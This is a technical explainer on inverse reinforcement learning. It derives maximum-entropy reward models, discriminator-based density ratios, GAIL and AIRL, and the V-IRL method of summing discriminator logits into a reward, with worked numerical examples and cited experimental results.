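# Recovering Reward Functions as Sums of Discriminators, and the Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning Family

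## Background: from behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given this function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Engineers use IRL when a task is easier to demonstrate than to score. Driving is the usual example, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even inserting a peg using camera images has a non-trivial reward function.

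*Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) includes a planning task that shows why recovering the reward can be useful even though copying the behaviour is simpler. An agent has to cross a plane from a start to a goal. Several routes are about equally good, and the expert uses all of them. Later, obstacles block some of the routes. An imitator that learned only one route may find it blocked. One that learned every route will still run into the obstacles on some attempts, and it has no guidance once it has to leave the demonstrated paths. With a reward that scores routes, a planner can use the new map to pick the best route still open.

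Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, make the same point with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A copied policy might include "turn right at this intersection", which is useless at an intersection the expert never visited. A recovered reward might instead favour roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, a preference that applies anywhere.

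Experiments partly support this. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) had a simulated point mass learn to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. The copied policy kept to its old path, as did agents trained on some of the learned rewards. Only one version of AIRL, the method the paper introduces, reached the goal consistently. A learned reward can therefore encode the old route as firmly as a policy does.

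### States, policies and soft values

At each time step t the agent is in a state sₜ (for a car, say, its position and speed) and takes an action aₜ. The dynamics T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) give the probability of each next state. A policy π(aₜ | sₜ) gives the probability of each action in each state. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory τ, and its probability is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the environment:

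p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ). The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

An agent that only maximises expected return never needs to randomise. If it can observe the full state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so plain optimality is a poor model of an expert who takes the left route on some days and the right route on others. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning changes the objective. At every step the agent collects its reward plus α times the entropy of its policy in that state, where entropy measures how spread out the action probabilities are and the temperature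 α sets how much spreading out is worth. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, write the solution with three linked quantities (for continuous actions, read the sum as an integral):

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

V(s) = α · log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α)

The soft Q-function Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses that follow under the optimal policy. The soft value V(s) combines the Q-values of all actions in a state, and approaches their maximum as α shrinks to zero. The soft advantage is the difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). By the last equation, the log-probability of an action is its advantage divided by the temperature, log π(a | s) = A(s, a) / α.

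A small road map in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows what the pooling does. Three routes lead from A to B, all with the same return R. At the first junction, one road is route 3 and the other leads to a second junction, where routes 1 and 2 split. Assume α = 1 and no discounting. With an ordinary maximum, both roads out of the first junction have value R, so a policy that weights actions by exp(Q) sends 50% of the traffic along route 3 and 25% along each of the others. With the soft value, the second junction is worth log(exp R + exp R) = R + log 2, which is higher than R because two routes lead on from it. The policy then takes the road to that junction with probability 2/3, and each route gets one third of the traffic.

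Ziebart and colleagues tested whether this matters on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their model, which gives routes with equal reward equal probability, predicted at least 90% of the driven distance on 53.0% of held-out trips. The model that splits probability junction by junction did so on 50.4%, a modest but statistically significant difference.

### The maximum-entropy model

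The same idea takes its simplest form when the agent chooses a whole trajectory x at once, as though picking one item from a menu. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the expert picks x with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

p(x) ∝ exp R(x), and therefore R(x) = log p(x) + constant

Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one whose reward is higher by log 2 ≈ 0.69 is twice as likely. In the five-step version of the planning task, where each step goes either up or down, there are 2⁵ = 32 routes with the same reward, so each has probability 1/32. If obstacles remove twelve of them, the other twenty keep their rewards, and each now has probability 1/20.

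The name "maximum entropy" comes from the argument for the exponential form. Many reward functions fit any set of demonstrations. If the only requirement is that the expert be optimal, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every behaviour is optimal under it. Ziebart and colleagues addressed this by considering all distributions that reproduce the measured features of the demonstrations, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and choosing the one with the highest entropy because it adds no further assumptions. This distribution has the exponential form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to very large populations of interacting agents, for the same reason.

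The formula carries over to sequences of steps if actions have deterministic outcomes, with the return replacing R(x). If outcomes are random, a trajectory's probability also depends on the dynamics, which the expert does not control. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would then favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Causal entropy avoids this by counting only the randomness of the action choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows at that moment.

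The model gives every trajectory some probability, so one clumsy demonstration does not refute it. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often deviate from the optimum in complex tasks. But the model treats all deviation as random, so an expert who makes the same mistake every time will appear to prefer that mistake.

Writing p(x) ∝ exp R(x) also fixes the scale of the reward by assumption. With a temperature α, the expert's distribution is proportional to exp(R(x)/α), so multiplying both the rewards and the temperature by ten leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the temperature can be folded into the reward, as it is in the first formula. A large gap between two recovered rewards therefore shows that the expert chose one trajectory far more consistently than the other, but not whether the expert cared a great deal about the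 difference or merely chose with little randomness.

In this one-shot setting, a perfect copy of the expert's distribution also gives the reward, since its log density equals R(x) up to a constant. Freymuth and colleagues use the log density of a copied policy as a baseline reward. The case for learning the reward separately has to rest on copies being imperfect. A policy must be something a computer can sample from, in practice often a mixture of a few Gaussians, whereas a reward only needs a value at each point and so can take a far more complicated shape.

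### Reading a density ratio off a classifier

If the reward is log p(x), we can't compute it because we don't know p and only have samples from it. Estimating a density from samples is hard in high dimensions, but a classifier offers a way to avoid estimating it directly.

Take some model q that can also produce samples. Build a data set in which half the samples are demonstrations from p and half come from q, and train a discriminator D(x) to output the probability that x came from the expert. The standard loss for this, binary cross-entropy, averages −log D(x) over the expert's samples and −log(1 − D(x)) over the model's. At any one point x the contribution to the loss is

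−½ p(x) log D(x) − ½ q(x) log(1 − D(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The logit is the discriminator's output before it becomes a probability, log(D(x) / (1 − D(x))). Substitute the ideal D(x), the shared denominator cancels, and what remains is

logit(x) = log(p(x) / q(x))

Suppose a trajectory has density 0.6 under the expert and 0.2 under the model. If the classes are balanced, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and its logit is log 3 ≈ 1.10, which means the trajectory is three times as likely under the expert. Arenz and Neumann derive the general case, in which the logit gains an offset equal to the log ratio of the class frequencies. With one expert sample for every three model samples, the offset is −log 3, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for the same trajectory. The offset is the same for every trajectory,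 so it doesn't change their ranking, but a logit of zero no longer means that the model matches the expert on that trajectory.

Rearranging the identity gives log p(x) = log q(x) + logit(x). If we can compute the density of q, we can correct log q to the expert's log density by adding the logit of one classifier. Under the maximum-entropy model, this log density is the reward. Summing discriminators means applying this correction repeatedly.

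One ideal classifier would be enough, but real classifiers only approximate it. Arenz and Neumann warn that the ratio is hardest to estimate in regions that neither the expert nor the current policy visits, since there is no data there. The ratio is also hard to estimate when p and q barely overlap. Log ratios of 20 and 70 both put the ideal output within a few billionths of 1, so the loss is almost the same for both, although they are very different rewards.

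### Two ways to miss a two-peaked expert

The choice of q matters as well, and most practical policies are simpler than the expert. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe an expert who avoids a tree by steering left or right with equal probability. What happens to a policy that can represent only one Gaussian depends on which of two measures of mismatch the training minimises:

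forward KL(p‖q) = average over the expert's samples of log(p(x)/q(x))

reverse KL(q‖p) = average over the model's samples of log(q(x)/p(x))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both versions are zero when p and q are equal. Forward KL averages over the expert's samples, and becomes very large if the expert does something to which the model assigns almost no probability. Reverse KL averages over the model's samples, and becomes very large if the model does something the expert would almost never do.

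Suppose the expert's steering has two equal peaks at −3 and +3, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The single Gaussian with the lowest forward KL matches the overall mean and variance, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 3.04. An alternative is a narrow Gaussian that matches one peak exactly. The scores for the two, in natural-log units, are as follows.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
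|---|---|---|
| Wide Gaussian between the peaks | 1.11 | 5.76 |
| Narrow Gaussian on one peak | 35.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is much lower for the wide Gaussian, even though that Gaussian's most likely action is to drive straight into the tree. Reverse KL is lower for a Gaussian that covers either one of the peaks and leaves out the other. Behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrated actions, minimises forward KL, and in the example of Ke and colleagues the resulting policy crashes.

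The 0.69 is log 2, an instance of a general rule. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves that if a distribution consists of separate peaks and the model reproduces one of them exactly, the reverse KL is −log of that peak's weight. A model that reproduces only the route the expert takes 90% of the time therefore has a reverse KL of just 0.105, so minimizing reverse KL does little to push the model toward rare alternatives. The same trade-off arises in training small language models to imitate large ones, as *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates with a two-peaked teacher and a one-peaked student.

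Ke and colleagues conclude that an imitator often needs only one peak, which seems right for an agent that will act in the world where it was trained. It is wrong for the planning task with blocked routes, where the routes left out are the ones that will matter later. Minimising forward KL takes only demonstrations and the model's own density, whereas minimising reverse KL requires log(p(x)/q(x)) at points the model produced, where p is unknown. The discriminator's logit estimates this quantity.

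### Potential shaping

When the expert chooses whole trajectories, the maximum-entropy model determines the reward up to an additive constant. Rewards assigned to individual steps are less constrained. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from a state s to a next state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes the optimal policy under the same dynamics. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive linear rescaling may change the optimal policy.

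## Fitting a single reward model: maximum entropy and its adversarial form

Potential shaping limits how precisely demonstrations can determine the rewards of individual steps. Within that limit, the standard approach is to write down a reward R_θ with adjustable parameters θ and choose the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable under the maximum-entropy model. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the log-likelihood of one demonstrated trajectory is

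log p_θ(τ) = R_θ(τ) − log Z_θ, where Z_θ = Σ exp R_θ(τ′)

The normalising constant Z_θ sums over every feasible trajectory τ′. It prevents the fit from raising all rewards indefinitely, because a parameter change improves the fit only if it raises the reward of the demonstrations by more than it raises the rewards of trajectories in general.

### Matching feature averages

The derivative of log Z_θ is the average of ∇R_θ over trajectories drawn from the model itself. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

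(average of ∇R_θ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R_θ over the model)

In the original form of maximum-entropy IRL, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and ∇R_θ is the list of features. The gradient is then the expert's average features minus the model's. Suppose one of two routes to work passes a stop sign, and the expert takes it on 20% of days. With a weight of zero on stop signs, the model takes each route half the time. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight falls. It settles at log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, where the model also passes the sign 20% of the time.

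Gleave and Toyer derive the same update by maximising causal entropy. In their derivation, the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints that make the policy match the expert's feature averages. If the true reward is linear in the features, a policy that matches these averages earns the expert's expected return under the true reward, even if the fitted weights are wrong. Successful imitation is therefore not in itself evidence that the method has found the right reward.

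When outcomes are random, the causal version of the likelihood applies, and the soft value of the starting state replaces log Z_θ. The two quantities are equal on the road map with three equally good routes. Summing over routes gives log Z_θ = log(3 exp R) = R + log 3, and the soft value of the first junction is log(exp R + exp(R + log 2)), which is also R + log 3.

This equivalence also shows why the constant is hard to compute, since computing it amounts to solving an entropy-regularised reinforcement learning problem, and each change to θ creates a new one. Listing every trajectory is infeasible because 50 steps with four actions each give about 10³⁰ of them. Working backwards through a table of states takes much less computation, but requires a small state space and known dynamics. Arenz and Neumann consider a full solution at every iteration feasible only for simple problems, such as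 low-dimensional discrete ones or those with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards.

### Estimating the constant by sampling

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, replaces the exact sum with samples. It draws trajectories from a sampler q whose density is easy to compute, and uses the identity

Z_θ = average over q's samples of exp R_θ(τ) / q(τ)

The importance weight exp R_θ(τ)/q(τ) corrects for trajectories that q produces too often or too rarely. The same weights let us use q's samples to estimate the gradient term that is an expectation under the model.

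How well this works depends on q. For example, if two trajectories have exp R equal to 1 and 99, then Z = 100. If q gives the better one a probability of only 1%, its weight is 99/0.01 = 9,900, while the other's is about 1. More than a third of batches of 100 samples will then miss the better trajectory and estimate Z as about 1. If q instead gives it a probability of 99%, the same as the model does, both weights are exactly 100 and a single sample is enough to recover Z.

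Guided cost learning therefore keeps moving the sampler q towards the model. After each reward update, it trains q for a few steps of reinforcement learning on the current reward plus entropy. The sampler need not become optimal, because the importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch. Fu and colleagues show that this training minimises the reverse KL divergence from q to the model, since the dynamics appear in both trajectory densities and cancel.

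The sampler minimises reverse KL, so it can concentrate on one peak. The estimate of Z would then be too small because it would miss the trajectories that are never sampled. The method reduces this risk by also drawing samples from a rough density model of the demonstrations, which covers the expert's region while the policy is still poor. According to Gleave and Toyer, the method also relied on a reward architecture and two regularisers that suited the goal-reaching tasks in its experiments.

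### GAIL and its vanishing reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon the same year, avoids the constant. It is based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real data. In GAIL, the policy is the generator. The discriminator D(s, a) classifies state-action pairs as coming from the expert or the policy, and its output provides the reward for training the policy.

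*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the shared ground between economics and machine learning, explains how GAIL follows from maximum-entropy IRL. GAIL matches the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, instead of a fixed list of feature averages. Expected return is the sum of each pair's visit count times its reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected return under any reward function. Training needs samples from the environment but no model of the dynamics.

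However, it leaves no usable reward behind. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction 80% of the time and the current policy 50%, and both reach the junction equally often. The ideal discriminator's logits are log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47 for left and log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92 for right. These push the policy to turn left more often, and both go to zero as it approaches 80%. Once the policy matches the expert everywhere, the ideal discriminator outputs one half for every pair, and a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer either turn.

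Fu and colleagues conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. Its logits reflected the expert's preference during training, but only relative to the policy at the time, and GAIL keeps only the latest discriminator.

### Building the policy into the discriminator

Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine proposed a remedy in 2016: give the discriminator a form in which the policy's density is a known ingredient. A survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), writes it with the normalising constant made explicit:

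D_θ(τ) = (exp R_θ(τ) / Z) / (exp R_θ(τ) / Z + q(τ))

The discriminator's logit is R_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), where training adjusts R_θ and q(τ) comes from the current policy. When the policy matches the expert, the output is still one half everywhere, but this now requires exp R_θ(τ)/Z = q(τ). R_θ must therefore equal the expert's log density plus a constant, which is the reward under the maximum-entropy model. R_θ still gives the reward even though the discriminator's output no longer distinguishes expert trajectories from the policy's.

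Fu and colleagues call this method GAN-GCL, for generative adversarial network guided cost learning, because training the policy also improves the sampler that estimates Z. The method had been proposed only in theory, and they believe they were the first to test it experimentally. It worked only on the simplest of four tasks. They found that a discriminator over whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. Such a discriminator has few expert examples to learn from, since fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each would supply only fifty trajectories, compared with 50,000 state-action pairs.

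Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) therefore classifies single steps:

D_θ(s, a) = exp f_θ(s, a) / (exp f_θ(s, a) + π(a | s))

Training starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train f to separate the demonstrations from these records with the binary cross-entropy loss. The values π(a | s) come from the policy, and only f changes.
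3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for the recorded steps.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reward in step 3 simplifies because log D and log(1 − D) share a denominator:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π(a | s) over the policy's own behaviour is the policy's entropy, so step 4 is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with temperature α = 1 and f in place of the reward.

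If the policy ends up equal to the expert's policy π_E and the discriminator is ideal, D is one half, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), which is the expert's soft advantage. At the junction, f ends at log 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for left and log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for right. This gap of 1.39 remains at the end of training, whereas GAIL's gap falls to zero.

Before that point, f contains something else as well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, stresses that the single-step discriminator is not what one gets by reducing the ideal trajectory classifier to one step. The logit of a trajectory is a sum of terms f − log π, and AIRL takes one of them as a local stand-in. An ideal classifier of single steps also has to account for how often the expert and the policy reach each state. Arenz and Neumann give the resulting formula, in which p(s) and q(s) are the state frequencies of the expert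 and the policy:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(p(s) / q(s))

If the expert reaches a state three times as often as the policy does, the difference adds log 3 ≈ 1.10 to f for every action there. This term draws the policy towards states it visits less often than the expert, and disappears as the visits even out. An f saved halfway through training therefore reflects both the expert's preferences and how the policy's state visits differed from the expert's at that point.

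Kang points out that the final f is only the log-probability of the expert's choices, which economists estimate directly from data in the mathematically equivalent dynamic discrete choice model. Freymuth and colleagues use the same kind of quantity, the log density of a copied policy, as a baseline. AIRL improves on behaviour cloning by running its policy in the environment and correcting it in the states it actually reaches. Behaviour cloning trains only on states the expert visited, so small errors can carry the policy into unfamiliar states from which it cannot recover. Fu and colleagues also split f into a reward term and a shaping term, to get from the advantage function to a reward that transfers to other dynamics.

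### AIRL's imitation scores

In 2017, Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The scores are average returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
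| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

GAIL scored about 10% higher than AIRL on Ant, a four-legged robot, and AIRL scored about 12% higher on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. Fu and colleagues call the overall difference negligible, which is reasonable for averages of five runs with no measure of spread. Many researchers at the time expected learning a reward first to be less efficient than imitating directly, and these scores are evidence against that. They are a weak test of how good f is as a reward, because each policy was evaluated in the environment where it had trained.

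Such scores can also mislead because of how episodes end, as Gleave and Toyer explain. In many simulated tasks an episode ends early if the robot falls, and implementations often assign a value of zero to everything after that. A reward that is always positive, such as −log(1 − D), then favours staying upright regardless of what the discriminator has learned. In Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the fall is enough to produce apparently competent behaviour. AIRL's f − log π can be positive or negative, but its loss leaves out the state after the end, so f cannot learn a value for that state. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

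### Does AIRL maximise the likelihood?

Fu and colleagues also argued that AIRL solves the maximum causal entropy problem, because the gradient of its discriminator equals the gradient of the likelihood. Their starting point is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, with samples drawn half from the expert and half from the policy. They then differentiate the discriminator's loss, written as the sum of its two averages. With the sign reversed, the result is the expert's average of ∇f minus a weighted average of ∇f over the same mixture, with weights

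exp f(s, a) / (½ exp f(s, a) + ½ π(a | s))

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by the policy's state frequency q(s) makes this fraction look like an importance weight with numerator q(s) exp f(s, a). They argue that if the policy is optimal for f, this numerator is the reward model's distribution, and the two gradients agree.

Arenz and Neumann (2020) found a mismatch in the denominator above. An importance weight must divide by the density the samples came from, which here is half expert and half policy, but this denominator is half reward model and half policy. The two are equal only if the reward model already matches the expert. Arenz and Neumann add that the numerator is right only if f also equals log π. Both conditions hold at the end of a successful run, but not while the reward model is still being learned.

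A one-step problem with two actions shows the size of the discrepancy. The expert chooses left with probability 0.8, the policy chooses it with probability 0.5, and exp f is 0.5 for both actions. The likelihood gradient for f(left) is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the mixture of samples, 65% of the actions are left. The correct weight for these samples is 0.5/0.65 ≈ 0.77, but AIRL's weight is 1, so its gradient is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15.

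This is exactly half the likelihood gradient. The agreement in direction follows from an equivalence that Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove for undiscounted problems in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*. They assume that f is already the soft advantage for the current reward R, and that π is the corresponding optimal policy. Then f = log π, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and its gradient is half the difference between the expert's and the policy's averages of ∇f. This holds even if the policy does not match the expert. Arenz and Neumann are right that the gradients differ before convergence, but under these assumptions they differ only by a factor of two, which is equivalent to a smaller step size.

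The proof ends with a gradient in f, but the likelihood gradient is in R, and the proof omits the step that connects them. In this method, f is R plus the expected potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over an undiscounted episode, all the potentials except the first and last cancel in expectation. The first has the same average for the expert and the policy, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Neither does the last if every episode ends in a state with a fixed potential. This argument requires the expected potentials to be computed with the true dynamics, but the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues uses learned dynamics.

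The more serious limitation is the assumption about f. Training the policy to optimality on f makes log π equal to the soft advantage of f. This equals f only if exp f(s, a) sums to one over the actions in every state, which the loss does not enforce during training. Suppose that in the example exp f is 1 for both actions instead of 0.5. The optimal policy is still 50/50, and the likelihood gradient is still +0.3 for left and −0.3 for right. But the discriminator now outputs 2/3, and its gradient is −0.07 for left and −0.27 for right. The gap between the actions still changes in the right direction, but f(left) falls, although maximum likelihood would raise it, because the discriminator is also correcting the overall level of f.

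Kang (2026) states that the discriminator's gradient has the same form as the likelihood gradient once a policy-dependent local measure replaces the intractable distribution over trajectories. The f from an unfinished run is therefore not a maximum-likelihood estimate in general. Arenz and Neumann justify AIRL without the likelihood by deriving it as a way of lowering the reverse KL divergence.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a different kind of support from econometrics, a 2023 result about estimators that use a logistic discriminator to tell real data from simulated data. In large samples, these estimators behave like the method of simulated moments with optimal weights. That method chooses parameters so that selected averages agree between simulated and real data, much as the original maximum-entropy method matches feature averages, but the discriminator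 finds the informative averages itself. The result applies to the estimate at the optimum and does not guarantee that alternately training a discriminator and a policy will reach that optimum.

### Recent variants

Zhan and colleagues designed their method for environments with random outcomes. Fu and colleagues' shaping term uses the next state that occurred, whereas Zhan and colleagues average over possible next states with a learned model of the dynamics. Their method also reuses old data and trains the policy partly on simulated trajectories. In a version of Hopper with random outcomes and 1,000 expert trajectories, it reached a return of 2798.8. Discriminator-actor-critic, an adversarial method that also reuses data but has no shaping term, reached 2007.1. Zhan and colleagues' method still reached 2694.5 without the simulated trajectories, so they explain little of the gain. However,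 discriminator-actor-critic's results varied by ±719.7, nearly as much as the gap between the two methods.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, adapts AIRL to written reasoning, with a language model as the policy and an expert's worked solutions as the demonstrations. The discriminator's positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's own solutions that reach the expert's answer. Its negative examples are the model's other solutions and, during a warm-up phase, altered copies of the expert's solutions. The logit therefore mainly distinguishes solutions that reach the right answer from those that don't, so one can't read it as the expert's log density relative to the policy's, as one can in AIRL.

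*Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) trains the student with two signals, one from a GAIL-style discriminator and one that works directly on actions.

Other researchers have moved away from the adversarial game. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) describes adversarial methods as the predominant approach to IRL, but proposes a non-adversarial one that constrains each reward update to keep learning stable. It also discusses coherent soft imitation learning, which first fits a policy to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, then extracts a reward by comparing this policy with a reference policy, and finally trains a new policy on that reward. Fitting the expert's action probabilities first is a natural shortcut, since AIRL's unrestricted f ends up as the log of those probabilities.

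## Building the reward as a sum of discriminators

AIRL trains one reward network and overwrites it in every round. Versatile inverse reinforcement learning (V-IRL; Freymuth et al.) trains a discriminator in each round, keeps all of them, and uses the sum of their logits as the reward. This reward scores whole trajectories, so under the maximum-entropy model its target is the expert's log density, log p(x), up to a constant.

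### Expected information maximization

V-IRL extends expected information maximization (EIM), a way of fitting mixture models to samples. *Expected Information Maximization Using the I-Projection for Mixture Density Estimation* (Becker, Arenz and Neumann, 2020) introduced EIM for data with many separate peaks. A mixture policy picks a component z, say one of ten Gaussians, with probability q(z) and then draws a trajectory from q(x | z), so different components can cover different routes.

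Expectation-maximization, the usual way to fit a mixture, minimises forward KL, so when a mixture has too few components, it places some between routes. EIM instead minimises reverse KL. Becker and colleagues compared the two on paths past three obstacles, where passing above or below each one gives eight kinds of path. EIM found most of the eight. Expectation-maximization missed some, and some of its components averaged several kinds together, which produced poor paths.

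Reverse KL is awkward to minimise here for two reasons. The expert's density p is unknown, and the log density of a mixture is the log of a sum, which ties all the components together. EIM deals with both by minimising an upper bound. If qₜ is the current model and q a candidate for the next one, the bound is

U(q) = (average over q's samples of log(qₜ(x)/p(x))) + KL(q(z)‖qₜ(z)) + (average over z of KL(q(x | z)‖qₜ(x | z)))

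Splitting log(q/p) into log(qₜ/p) + log(q/qₜ) shows why this is an upper bound. The reverse KL from q to p is then the first term of U plus KL(q(x)‖qₜ(x)). The other two terms of U add up to the KL divergence between the joint distributions of x and z under q and qₜ, which is never smaller than KL(q(x)‖qₜ(x)). At q = qₜ both divergences are zero, so the bound is exact. Any q with a lower U than qₜ therefore also has a lower reverse KL to the expert.

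The bound treats each component separately, so EIM can update the Gaussians one at a time. The unknown density appears only in the ratio qₜ/p, which a discriminator can estimate. From here on, φₜ(x) is the logit of the discriminator in round t, and it estimates log(p(x)/qₜ(x)). (Becker and colleagues train theirs to recognise the model's samples, so their logit has the opposite sign.)

The divergence terms also stop the update from moving the model too far. Suppose the model and the expert are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, the model centred on 0 and the expert on 2. The log ratio is then 2x − 2, so a model that only maximised its average log ratio would keep moving right forever. If we also subtract its divergence from the old model, a model centred on m scores 2m − 2 − m²/2, which is highest at the expert's mean, m = 2. An adversarial method instead has to prevent the drift by taking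 small steps and retraining the discriminator after each one. When Becker and colleagues removed the divergence terms, results got much worse in low dimensions. In high dimensions, the discriminator's errors mattered more.

EIM ends with a mixture and a discriminator whose logit is close to zero, so the only reward it provides is the log density of the mixture.

### From the bound to a sum

V-IRL asks which distribution would minimise the bound if the next model did not have to be a mixture of Gaussians. With the logit in place of the log ratio, the bound is

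U(q) = −(average of φₜ(x) over q's samples) + KL(q(x, z)‖qₜ(x, z))

Let Zₜ be the average of exp φₜ(x) over samples from qₜ. Moving the logit inside the divergence gives

U(q) = KL(q(x, z) ‖ qₜ(x, z) exp φₜ(x) / Zₜ) − log Zₜ

Since Zₜ does not depend on q, the minimum is where the divergence is zero. Summing over z then leaves

qₜ₊₁(x) = qₜ(x) exp φₜ(x) / Zₜ

In logarithms, log qₜ₊₁(x) = log qₜ(x) + φₜ(x) − log Zₜ. Each round adds one logit and one constant. If the running model matches the expert after T rounds, unrolling this back to the starting model q₀ gives

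R(x) = log q₀(x) + φ₀(x) + φ₁(x) + … + φ_{T−1}(x)

This is the cumulative reward. It omits the constants log Zₜ, which are the same for every trajectory and so do not affect their ranking. If q₀ is uniform, its log density is also constant and can be dropped, so the reward is the sum of the logits.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses the term "residual energy-based model" for a base density multiplied by an exponential correction. Adding logits multiplies densities, so one strongly negative logit can remove nearly all the probability that earlier rounds wrongly put in a region. If the densities were instead combined in a weighted average, a later model could only dilute the misplaced probability.

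Before V-IRL, *Boosted Generative Models* (Grover and Ermon, 2017) used the same update to improve density models in general, with an adjustable weight on each logit. In one experiment, the data came from four Gaussians and the starting model had only two. Its average negative log-likelihood on test data (lower is better) was 4.69. Two rounds of averaging in further models reduced this to 4.64, while two rounds of multiplying in discriminators reduced it to 4.42. V-IRL added the interpretation of the accumulated sum as a reward, and trained a policy alongside it to supply samples.

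### The algorithm

V-IRL starts with a set of demonstrations, a starting density q₀, and an initial sampling policy q̃₀. Round t goes as follows:

1. Draw trajectories from the sampling policy q̃ₜ and train φₜ to tell the demonstrations from them, using binary cross-entropy. Each drawn trajectory has an importance weight proportional to qₜ(x)/q̃ₜ(x), so that the weighted set stands in for samples from the running model.
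2. Add the new logit to the total, log qₜ₊₁(x) = log qₜ(x) + φₜ(x). This step involves no training. The program only has to keep the network.
3. Refit the sampling policy to the new running model by minimising the reverse KL from q̃ₜ₊₁ to qₜ₊₁. Freymuth and colleagues do this with variational inference by policy search (VIPS), which fits a Gaussian mixture to a density known only up to a constant.
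4. Stop if the process has converged, and return log qₜ₊₁ as the reward and q̃ₜ₊₁ as a policy for it. Otherwise start the next round.

Step 3 of Freymuth and colleagues' pseudocode fits the policy to qₜ. This looks like a mistake, because the policy would then be one round behind the reward that the algorithm returns with it.

EIM uses a single model both to produce samples and to represent what the method has learned. V-IRL uses a separate model for each. Its running model can take any shape the networks can express but cannot be sampled directly, so samples come from a policy that is easy to sample but only a rough fit. The policy's errors do not enter the reward directly, because the weights in step 1 make p/qₜ the discriminator's target regardless of the policy. With a finite number of samples, this holds only approximately, and it fails in regions the policy never reaches.

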